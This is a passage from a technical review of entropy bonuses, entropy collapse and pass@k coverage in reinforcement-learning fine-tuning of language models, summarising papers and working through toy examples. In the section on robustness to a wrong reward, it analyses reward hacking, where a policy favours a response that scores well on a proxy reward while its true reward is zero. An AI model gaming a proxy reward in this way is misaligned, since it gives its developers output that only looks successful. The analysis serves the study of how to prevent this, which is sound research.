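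Mei and colleagues prove that the entropy bonus also improves on the $1/t$ convergence rate of ordinary policy gradients. After $t$ steps, the gap to the best entropy-regularised policy shrinks like $e^{-ct}$, so each further digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every state. For tasks with several steps, it also assumes that training can begin from any state, whereas a language model begins from a prompt and reaches a half-written solution only by writing it.

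The theorem has two further limitations for a narrow start. First, the policy converges to $e^{r/\alpha}/Z$, which doesn't maximise reward. In the three-strategy example, it still chooses A 12% of the time. Second, although the starting policy no longer affects the final policy, it still affects how quickly training converges, because the rate $c$ depends on the lowest probability that any action reaches during training, and that depends on the start.

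Mei and colleagues suggest removing the bias by training with the bonus until the best action is at least as likely as any other, then switching the bonus off. In theory, a bad start also no longer affects the second stage. But the number of steps in the first stage can grow like $e^{1/\alpha}$, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ that factor is nearly 500 million.

Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) relax the assumption of separate logits in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*. They prove the exponential rate for policies whose logits are a weighted sum of fixed features, assuming that the features can represent the value of each action and that training runs in continuous time. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks, which learn their own features.

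### Robustness to a wrong reward

The argument for entropy that bears most directly on reward hacking comes from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They prove that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions. The proof assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability, and sets $\alpha$ to one, which only fixes the units of reward. For a single choice among a finite number of responses, the result amounts to an inequality. If training uses the reward $r$ and the true reward is $\tilde r$, then

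$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \alpha \ln \sum_a e^{(r(a) - \tilde r(a))/\alpha}$$

The last term is the amount by which error in the reward weakens the guarantee. It grows quickly if $r$ overrates even one response by much more than $\alpha$, so the guarantee is useful only for reward functions that are nowhere far below the training reward.

Reward hacking is often an error of the excluded kind. Suppose there are two responses, a hack with a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of zero, and an honest solution with a proxy and true reward of 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the maximum-entropy policy chooses the hack 98% of the time. The inequality still holds, but it guarantees a true reward of only about 0.001. Entropy helps more when the proxy gives both responses the same reward. If both scored 1.0, the policy would choose each half the time, whereas plain reward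 maximisation would also allow a policy that always hacks.

A KL penalty can protect against the hack where entropy doesn't, if the starting policy rarely produces that hack. In the earlier example, the rare response with the higher score stayed at about 1 in 9,200. If that response is a hack, its rarity in the starting policy is an advantage. The only reward in the formula is the proxy, so the penalty keeps rare good responses and rare hacks equally rare.

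The Bayesian reading takes the reward model as given, but Korbak and colleagues warn that a learned reward model is always a proxy with exploitable errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same distance from the original model, explicit KL penalties led to higher proxy reward but no higher true reward.

Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem concerns changes in the environment's dynamics, meaning how it responds to actions. For a policy to do well on a positive reward $r$ under changed dynamics, the theorem requires training it on a more pessimistic reward based on $\ln r$, with a term for how unpredictable the environment is. The size of the set of changes the theorem covers is at least the policy's entropy.

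In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to put a peg in a hole. Both standard and maximum-entropy training succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly, but only the maximum-entropy policy, which had learned many routes, still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. For a model that writes a single answer, the dynamics just add each token to the text, and they never change. The theorem is more relevant to models that use tools, because a tool's outputs can differ from those in training.

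### Why the theory fits language models badly

Robots and games usually offer far fewer choices than a language model has. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 tokens, and the logarithm of that number is about 5,756 nats. A policy that averages 0.3 nats per token has a total entropy of only 150 nats. With these figures and $\alpha = 0.001$, the robustness inequality guarantees only that the true reward is no more than 5.6 below the training reward, even when the reward has no error. This bound is uninformative for rewards between zero and one, which can't differ by more than one.

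Shen finds the same difficulty in the optimum itself. For a softmax policy whose entropy-regularised gradient has a length of at most $\varepsilon$, the shortfall from the best reward on a prompt is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha C} + \alpha \ln \frac{N}{N^*}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible responses and $N^*$ the number of optimal ones. The constant $C$ depends on how likely the policy is to reach each partial response and on the probability of its least likely next token. The bonus improves the first term, which depends on $\varepsilon^2$ rather than on $\varepsilon$ as in the bound without a bonus. The second term is the bias, which grows with vocabulary size, response length and the rarity of optimal responses.

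Even with $e^{150}$ optimal responses of 500 tokens, $\ln(N/N^*)$ is about 5,600. At $\alpha = 0.002$ the bias term is 11, on a task where the highest reward is 1. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove the bonus does harm. It also depends on how the software applies the bonus. Averaging entropy over the tokens instead of summing it divides the effective $\alpha$ by 500, which lowers the term to 0.02 but weakens the incentive to stay random by the same factor.

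The useful range of $\alpha$ can be narrow, even for the choice of a single token. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. The maximum-entropy policy chooses the rewarded token 99.98% of the time at $\alpha = 0.05$, but only 18% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, because there are so many other tokens. The KL-penalised optimum avoids this problem because a trained model already gives nearly all of the unrewarded tokens almost no probability. An entropy bonus discards the starting policy's bias against rare methods, but also its knowledge of which strings are sensible text.

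Shen tested the effect of sparse good answers in a one-step task with 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 optimal actions earned a reward of 1.0, another 500 actions earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. The optimal actions began with somewhat higher logits on average, to imitate pretraining. An entropy bonus improved on training without one when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but not when there were 5 or 1. At the start, a batch of 64 samples contained an optimal action about 2.6% of the time when there were 15 and 0.2% of the time when there was one. Spreading extra randomness over 100,000 actions does little to raise the chance of sampling an optimal one.

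The bonus also rewards the wrong kind of variety, favouring varied wording over varied methods. Of the two quadratic-solving models in the first section, the one that always factorises but varies its wording has 60 nats of entropy over 200 tokens, and the one that uses three methods has 1.1. A bonus on total entropy therefore rewards the model with one method about 55 times as much as the model with three. Varying the choice among three methods can never add more than 1.1 nats.

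Mei and colleagues raise a related objection. They present entropy as an aid to optimisation but doubt that it solves exploration, because it does not reflect what the policy has yet to learn. A rare action receives the same credit whether its value is already well known or the policy has never tried it.

Shen proposes computing the entropy over only the tokens that the current policy ranks highest, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. In the one-step task, this "clamped" bonus helped even when optimal actions were sparse; its results on language models are discussed with the other remedies. The method removes most of the bias by assuming that tokens ranked near the bottom after pretraining and fine-tuning are unlikely to be good. The starting policy therefore matters again, because the bonus does not directly raise the probability of a useful token that the policy has already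 pushed below the cut-off.

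## How does entropy fall during reward fine-tuning, and does it set a ceiling?

Recent RLVR recipes mostly omit an entropy bonus, and without one the policy usually becomes nearly deterministic early in training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this fall across many models and fitted a formula relating entropy to accuracy. The formula implies a ceiling, because accuracy stops rising once entropy has run out. It doesn't imply that a model that starts with little entropy must finish lower, and later experiments have cast doubt on the link between entropy and accuracy itself.

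### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They applied RL directly to each base model, with eight responses per prompt and neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these shares had reached 94% and 93%.

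When they plotted accuracy $R$ against average token entropy $H$, the points lay close to a curve of the form

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to each model and dataset. Since $e^H$ is an effective number of options per token, accuracy rises by $a$ for each effective option the policy gives up. At zero entropy $e^H$ is 1, so the highest accuracy on the curve is $b - a$.

The curve, which has two coefficients, fits more than 200 measurements. Cui and colleagues used it to predict accuracy from the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs. Over the next 200 steps, the root-mean-square error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms left the curve unchanged, but the coefficients depended on the training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, they also changed smoothly with model size.

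A close fit doesn't show that losing entropy produces the gain in accuracy. Suppose accuracy approaches a final value $R_\infty$ exponentially, and $e^H$ approaches 1 at the same rate:

$$R = R_\infty - c\,e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad e^H = 1 + d\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Eliminating $t$ gives $R = R_\infty - (c/d)(e^H - 1)$, which is the fitted law with $a = c/d$. Any two quantities that level off together in this way would trace the same curve, even if neither affected the other. In that case $b - a$ is just the accuracy at which the run levelled off.

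Cui and colleagues note that entropy behaved differently in other groups' runs, which used different starting models or data from another policy, and they don't present the law as universal. They attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in unmodified training, not to an intrinsic limit of RL. In their experiments, restraining updates on the few tokens that reduced entropy most let models reach higher final scores than ordinary GRPO, so the ceiling of $b - a$ applies to one training recipe.

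### What the law implies for a sharper start

For a policy that starts with accuracy $R_0$ and entropy $H_0$, the law rearranges to

$$b - a = R_0 + a\,(e^{H_0} - 1)$$

The last term is the accuracy still to be gained. If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, the ceiling is 0.40. A policy on this curve with 0.5 nats of entropy has an accuracy of 0.21 and can gain 0.19, while one with 0.2 nats has an accuracy of 0.33 and can gain 0.07. If sharpening only moved a model along its curve, the model would start RL with higher accuracy, improve less and finish at the same accuracy.

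Sharpening therefore leads to a worse endpoint only if it changes $a$ or $b$. If $a$ stays the same, the formula gives the accuracy gain needed to offset a given loss of entropy. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 nats removes 0.43 effective options per token, so sharpening has to raise accuracy by 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.13, to keep the ceiling unchanged. If accuracy rises by only 0.05, the ceiling drops from 0.40 to 0.32. If it rises by 0.20, perhaps because SFT taught the model correct methods it didn't know, the ceiling goes up. Sharpening around a wrong answer lowers the ceiling most, because it reduces both accuracy and entropy.

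Cui and colleagues did not run this test. They relate $a$ and $b$ to model size and training data, and nearly all their runs start from base models. They report that the same form of curve fits Qwen2.5's instruct models, which had already been fine-tuned, but they do not compare those coefficients with the base models'. Comparing model families would not answer the question either, because some families were trained on easier problems than others. They only conjecture that language models' narrowed output distributions might hinder exploration during RL. Their results are good evidence that entropy and accuracy level off together in unmodified training, but they provide no evidence that a sharper start lowers the ceiling.

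### Why rewarding likely actions lowers entropy

The direction of the entropy change follows from the softmax function. A small change $d\theta$ in the logits changes each probability by

$$d\pi(a) = \pi(a)\Big[d\theta_a - \sum_b \pi(b)\, d\theta_b\Big]$$

Because the probability changes sum to zero, the entropy changes by $-\sum_a \ln \pi(a)\, d\pi(a)$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives a covariance:

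$$dH = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, d\theta_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong mostly to actions that were already likely. A policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $A$ is the advantage, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Cui and colleagues derive this rule as a first-order approximation, assuming a separate logit for each action in each state.

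The earlier three-strategy example shows how the parts add up. A, B and failure start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and sharpening squares them. Entropy is in nats, and the changes are per unit of learning rate.

| | Broad start | Sharpened start |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before the step | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Change from raising A's logit | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Change from raising B's logit | +0.008 | +0.001 |
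| Change from lowering failure's logit | −0.013 | −0.020 |
| Total change | −0.025 | −0.042 |

Rewarding the rare strategy raises entropy from both starting policies, but only a tenth as much from the sharpened one. The sharpened policy starts with less entropy and loses it 1.7 times as fast. Further sharpening doesn't keep speeding up this loss. If the probabilities are squared a second time, the first step removes only 0.010 nats, because all the gradients have become small.

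Cui and colleagues checked the rule in a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action. The measured covariance closely tracked the step-to-step drop in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts, where the likely responses tend to be right, than on hard ones. A confident, mostly correct policy should therefore lose entropy fastest, while a confident but wrong one can regain entropy if it samples a rare correct response.

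A small number of tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first training step, covariance averaged 5.65 among the 0.02% of tokens where it was highest, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

### What happens at a single token

Two papers from 2026 work out the effect of one sampled token. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start with the simplest case, in which training raises the logit of one token by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the token has probability $p$ and the entropy at that position is $H$, then

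$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p\,(H + \ln p)$$

Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability $p$ is above the threshold $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of options, and raises entropy if $p$ is below it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. In the table above, the threshold for the broad start is 0.41, so A is above it and B and failure are below it.

A GRPO update also shifts the logits of the tokens that the policy didn't sample. With $S_i = p_i(H + \ln p_i)$ and an effective step size $\alpha$ that includes the advantage, the change after sampling token $k$ becomes

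$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

At a position where one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, rewarding the common token lowers entropy by about 0.005 per unit of $\alpha$. Rewarding a rare one raises it by 0.17, or 32 times as much, but the policy draws the common token 32 times as often as the rare ones combined. If every draw had the same advantage, the two effects would cancel exactly on average. Wang and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any distribution. To first order, then, entropy falls because likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, not because policy-gradient updates have a built-in tendency to lower it.

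*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and argues that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse, because a policy samples its likely tokens more often. The exact cancellation weakens this argument as a claim about averages. The argument is more convincing for small samples, since eight draws at the position above miss all three rare tokens 78% of the time. When the responses pass, most batches of eight lower entropy slightly, and recovery depends on occasionally drawing a rare token in a response that also passes.

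Experiments support the formula. When Wang and colleagues trained on rewarded responses, entropy fell if they kept only the updates to tokens above the threshold and rose if they kept only those below it. The results reversed for penalised responses. Zhang and colleagues split all updates by their predicted effect on entropy. A run with only the entropy-lowering updates gained reward quickly, then ran out of entropy and became unstable. A run with only the entropy-raising updates kept its entropy but learned the task poorly. The policy therefore seems to learn much of the task through the same updates that narrow it.

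Falling entropy can still stop learning by removing the differences in reward that GRPO needs. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a variant that skipped the updates with the most extreme effects on entropy. They found that ordinary GRPO left the model with more problems that it either always solved or always failed.

### Accuracy without a loss of entropy

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B could gain accuracy without using up entropy. They used the model's entropy before training, about 0.37, as a target. Whenever entropy was below the target, they applied an entropy bonus and strengthened it until entropy recovered.

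Entropy fell at first, then rose and fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 34%, compared with 31% under ordinary GRPO. The average gap over five mathematics benchmarks was much smaller, at 45.4% against 45.0%. Entropy averaged 0.31 in this run and 0.018 in the GRPO run. If both runs lay on the same curve from Cui and colleagues, with $a = 0.3$, the high-entropy run should have scored about 10 points lower than the GRPO run.

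That doesn't refute the law as Cui and colleagues state it, because they restrict it to training without entropy control. It does show that a model can make the same gains without giving up its entropy. Jin and colleagues also trained the model with many other variants of GRPO, including these:

| Training variant | Entropy | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% |
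| Advantages adjusted by an entropy term | 0.017 | 45.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Positive advantages reweighted to keep entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% |
| Entropy bonus with the starting entropy as target | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The model scored 20.4% before training, so every variant more than doubled its accuracy. The two best runs had entropies that differed by a factor of eleven, and the runs with the lowest and highest entropy both did worse than ordinary GRPO. Differences of under a point are too small to rank the methods, but these figures show little sign of a ceiling set by entropy.

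The pattern is similar when GRPO makes more updates from each batch of samples. Going from one update to four cut entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Average accuracy rose from 44.1% to 45.0%, but pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Low entropy may therefore reduce success over many attempts without lowering average accuracy.

The relationship between entropy and accuracy also varied between benchmarks. After training on mathematics alone, their rank correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but 0.63 on a test of instruction following and 0.09 on MATH500. Low entropy was, however, associated with poor calibration. GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them, and this problem was worse in runs where entropy collapsed more severely.

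### Does lower entropy cause higher accuracy?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) separated entropy from learning by training models with random rewards, using a coin flip for each response regardless of whether it was right. The covariance rule predicts no change in entropy here, because the advantages are unrelated to the probabilities.

Entropy still changed, and the direction depended on clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move a token's probability. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, so higher entropy went with better performance in these runs.

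Chen and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order term that the covariance rule omits. For a policy with two actions, they calculate that random rewards without clipping lower entropy on average when the more likely action has a probability below 0.824, and raise it when the probability is higher. Random rewards alone can therefore raise the entropy of a very sharp policy, although clipping can outweigh this effect and drive entropy down.

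Chen and colleagues also found that concentrating a policy helps only when it concentrates on correct answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without much improvement. Two stronger models improved steadily in early training on the same problems. They conclude that policy entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

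Chen and colleagues' evidence rules out the simplest causal explanation, that lower entropy by itself makes a model more accurate. It is less informative about ordinary RLVR, where the reward does identify correct answers and a policy with no entropy cannot find better ones. They also did not vary a model's starting entropy while holding its starting accuracy fixed, which is necessary to test whether a sharp starting policy limits what reinforcement learning can reach.

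### When entropy rises too far

Keeping entropy high can also do harm. Cui and colleagues tested a standard entropy bonus with several coefficients. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy rise out of control (an "entropy explosion"). A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. A KL penalty towards a reference model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

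An entropy explosion started by a large bonus probably reinforces itself. Once the policy spreads probability over unsuitable tokens, its responses start to fail. When every response in a group fails, only the bonus still changes the policy. Wang and colleagues also saw entropy rise uncontrollably without a bonus when they blocked the entropy-lowering updates from rewarded responses.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on random rewards without clipping. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply around step 150 as the gradients exploded. Oversized updates caused the fall, so this run doesn't show what high entropy alone would have done.

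### A derived law, and whose entropy it describes

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives the entropy–performance law from a model of RL, as a side result of a paper about pass@k. Each strategy $j$ has an average success rate $f_j$, and the best has success rate $b$. After training for a time $\tau$, the policy chooses strategies with probability

$$w_j \propto w_{0,j}\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

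where $w_0$ is the starting policy. This holds exactly for natural policy gradient. Liu assumes a uniform $w_0$ and supposes that the number of strategies within a small gap $g$ of the best grows like $g^\kappa$. The average gap that remains after time $\tau$ is then about $\kappa/\tau$, so $b - R \approx \kappa/\tau$. The number of strategies still in use shrinks like $\tau^{-\kappa}$, so $H$ is a constant minus $\kappa \ln \tau$. Eliminating $\tau$ gives

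$$b - R \approx a_\kappa\, e^{H/\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is the form Cui and colleagues fitted. The exponent $\kappa$ measures how crowded the strategies are near the best one. Losing one nat of entropy multiplies the shortfall from the best strategy by 0.37 when $\kappa = 1$, by 0.14 when $\kappa = 0.5$ and by 0.61 when $\kappa = 2$. The same loss of entropy can therefore bring very different gains on different tasks.

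The derivation also casts doubt on the ceiling. In Liu's model, a policy that puts all its probability on the single best strategy has zero entropy and an accuracy of $b$, whereas the formula would give $b - a$. These values don't contradict each other, because the formula applies only to a middle range of training, but the model therefore doesn't support extending the curve to zero entropy to find a ceiling.

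A uniform starting policy is as far from a sharp one as possible, so the $\kappa$ law cannot show what sharpening does to the curve. For other starts Liu gives the rate at which entropy changes:

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\mathrm{Cov}(f, \ln w_0) - \tau\, \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Both terms depend on the current policy's probabilities. At $\tau = 0$ only the covariance remains, so entropy initially rises if the better strategies began with lower probabilities and falls if they began with higher ones. A policy sharpened around a mediocre strategy could therefore gain entropy early in training, assuming exact updates. A real run has to sample the better strategy before it can reinforce it.

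Liu's $H$ is strategy entropy, while Cui and colleagues measured token entropy, and the two can move in opposite directions. In one of Liu's numerical examples, token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while strategy entropy falls from 2.77 to 2.14, which reduces the effective number of strategies from about 16 to 8.5. Token entropy rises because the policy spreads its probability more widely within the strategies that survive. A developer who monitored only token entropy could mistake this for wider exploration. The example is a calculation on an artificial policy, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in trained language models.

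## Does reinforcement learning shrink the set of problems a model can solve?

RL usually raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but it doesn't necessarily let the model solve more problems when it gets many attempts. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models solve more problems than their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts at each problem. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether RL shrinks the set of problems a model can solve. The answer matters for sharp starting policies, because a later round of RL has almost nothing to reinforce when the policy almost never produces a solution.

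### Base models overtake at large k

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other groups had trained with GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics problems with images, where RL had started from instruction-tuned models.

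Yue and colleagues then ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems. Pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They also found that, for Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved.

Changing the training recipe did little to close the gap with the base model. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model at larger k. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model. Across six RL algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

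Lower entropy explained only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but remained below the base model's. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k tested.

They conclude that the base model bounds what current RLVR can achieve, because the trained model's lines of reasoning are already in the base model's distribution. The evidence for this stronger claim is weaker. On AIME 2024, the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, but that test used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

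*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. It counts a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
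| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but they would be equal on average if training had changed nothing. The excess of losses is therefore more informative than either count.

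The raw counts make RL look worse than the rates do, because the starting models already solved most of the problems, so there were more to lose than to gain. The ProRL model lost 175 of the 2,563 problems its starting model could solve (6.8%) and gained 48 of the 841 it couldn't (5.7%), for a net loss of 127 problems out of 3,404.

RL had different effects on two of the puzzle tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, and both the starting model and the trained model solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the problems and the trained model solved 30%.

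### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a model knows two methods for solving the problems on a test. Method A always solves 60% of them, method B always solves the other 40%, and no problem can be solved by both. The model can't tell which method a problem needs, so it picks between them with the same probabilities for every problem.

If method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%, a model that picks each method half the time has a 50% chance on every problem. If training moves it to 90% A and 10% B, pass@1 rises to $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. But the model now has a $0.9^8$, or 43%, chance of never trying method B in eight attempts, so pass@8 falls to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.57$, or about 0.83.

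| | A 50%, B 50% | A 90%, B 10% | A 99.9%, B 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Pass@256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Training on average reward favours A because it works more often, and policy gradients also reinforce whichever method the model already uses more. At a 90/10 split, the model can still solve every problem within 256 attempts. A shortfall at $k = 8$ is therefore weaker evidence of a lost ability than one that persists over thousands of attempts. Moving from 90/10 to 99.9/0.1 adds less than two points to pass@1 and removes almost a third of pass@256.

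The conflict arises only because the model uses the same mixture on every problem. If RL taught it to recognise which problems need B, pass@1 and pass@8 could both reach 1.

### Liu's no-free-lunch theorem

Liu, whose derivation of the entropy–performance law appeared in the previous section, extends this example to any number of strategies. Strategy $j$ solves prompt $x$ with a fixed probability $q_{xj}$, and the policy chooses strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$ whatever the prompt is. The chance of solving prompt $x$ is then

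$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}$$

Liu's first assumption, exclusivity, is that every strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can. Any change to the policy, including one that raises pass@1, has to take probability from at least one strategy, so it lowers the success rate on the prompts that only that strategy can solve.

Liu proves that RL can't improve the average without harming some prompt exactly when every prompt can be given a positive weight such that all strategies have the same weighted total. Exclusivity is sufficient for this but not necessary. In the two-method example with 100 problems, a weight of 1 for each of A's 60 problems and 1.5 for each of B's 40 gives both methods a total of 60. Every mixture of the two has that same total, so a gain on one problem always comes with a loss on another.

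Liu adds a coverage assumption, because a loss on some prompt is not enough for the base model to overtake the trained one. The assumption is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the prompts the base model finds hardest. Training takes probability from all of these strategies, so the lowest success rate on any prompt in the set falls. At large $k$, nearly all the remaining failures are on the hardest prompts, so the base model eventually does better.

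Liu also shows where the theorem stops. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best one on some prompt. Consider these success rates:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A policy that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the rest succeeds on the three prompts 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. Switching entirely to strategy 3 raises these rates to 96%, 96% and 100%. Average accuracy rises by 17 points and no prompt gets worse, because strategy 3 is nearly as good as strategies 1 and 2 on the prompts they specialize in.

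The coverage assumption can fail too. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest prompts, training may lower success on other prompts without the pass@k curves crossing. In Liu's simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases that satisfied the assumption. For cases that violated it, the paper reports crossings in none of 400 in the main text but in 15% in the appendix.

For cases where the theorem does apply, Liu calculates the highest possible pass@1 when no problem's success rate may fall below a fraction $\gamma$ of its original value. In the two-method example, starting from 50/50, B must keep a probability of at least $0.5\gamma$, so pass@1 can be at most $0.6 - 0.1\gamma$. This limit is 0.50 if no success rate may fall ($\gamma = 1$), and rises to 0.58, the pass@1 of the 90/10 policy, if B's problems may fall to a fifth of their original rate ($\gamma = 0.2$).

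Liu concludes that RL can't widen the range of problems a model can reason through. Liu's theoretical model largely assumes this, because training in it can change only how often the policy uses each strategy, and can't add strategies or make the policy better at carrying them out. It also matters that the policy uses one mixture of strategies for all prompts. Liu proves that if every prompt had its own policy and training used exact gradients, no prompt's success rate would ever fall. A language model is between these two cases, because it shares weights across prompts but can respond differently to each one.

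Exact exclusivity is also unlikely in practice, and it contradicts the assumption in Liu's appendix that every strategy has some chance of succeeding on every prompt. A relaxed version avoids the contradiction by allowing small overlaps. If there are ten strategies and each solves its own prompts at least half the time, this version requires the others to succeed on those prompts less than 2.8% of the time.

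Liu checked the prediction against published results for Qwen2.5-7B, but did not train a model to test any of this. On a set of competition problems, GRPO's lead over the base model shrank from 14.9 points at $k = 1$ to 3.0 at $k = 64$, and at $k = 256$ GRPO trailed by 0.8. On MATH500, the base model had not overtaken GRPO by $k = 256$. Both results fit the theory, but the theory allows either outcome unless someone first establishes which strategies solve which problems.

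### Problems gained and lost during training

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. They point out that most RLVR updates come from problems whose pass@256 is already close to 1. If one of eight training samples succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of 256 straight failures is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on such a problem can raise pass@1, but it also concentrates the policy, which can make other problems harder to solve.

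Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Its average pass@256 on two held-out benchmarks fell from 79.7% before training to 75.2% after five passes and 70.6% after 20. About half of that decline came in the last 15 passes, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

On three held-out benchmarks, the base model failed 265 of 976 problems on all 256 attempts. After two passes of training, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

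Many of the gains could be luck. If a problem's true success rate hasn't changed and only one correct response appears in the two sets of 256 samples, it will come from the later set half the time. Only 17 of the 38 gained problems had at least two correct responses, and only three had at least five, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The losses are less likely to be luck, because 32 of the lost problems also had at least five correct responses, in their case from the base model.

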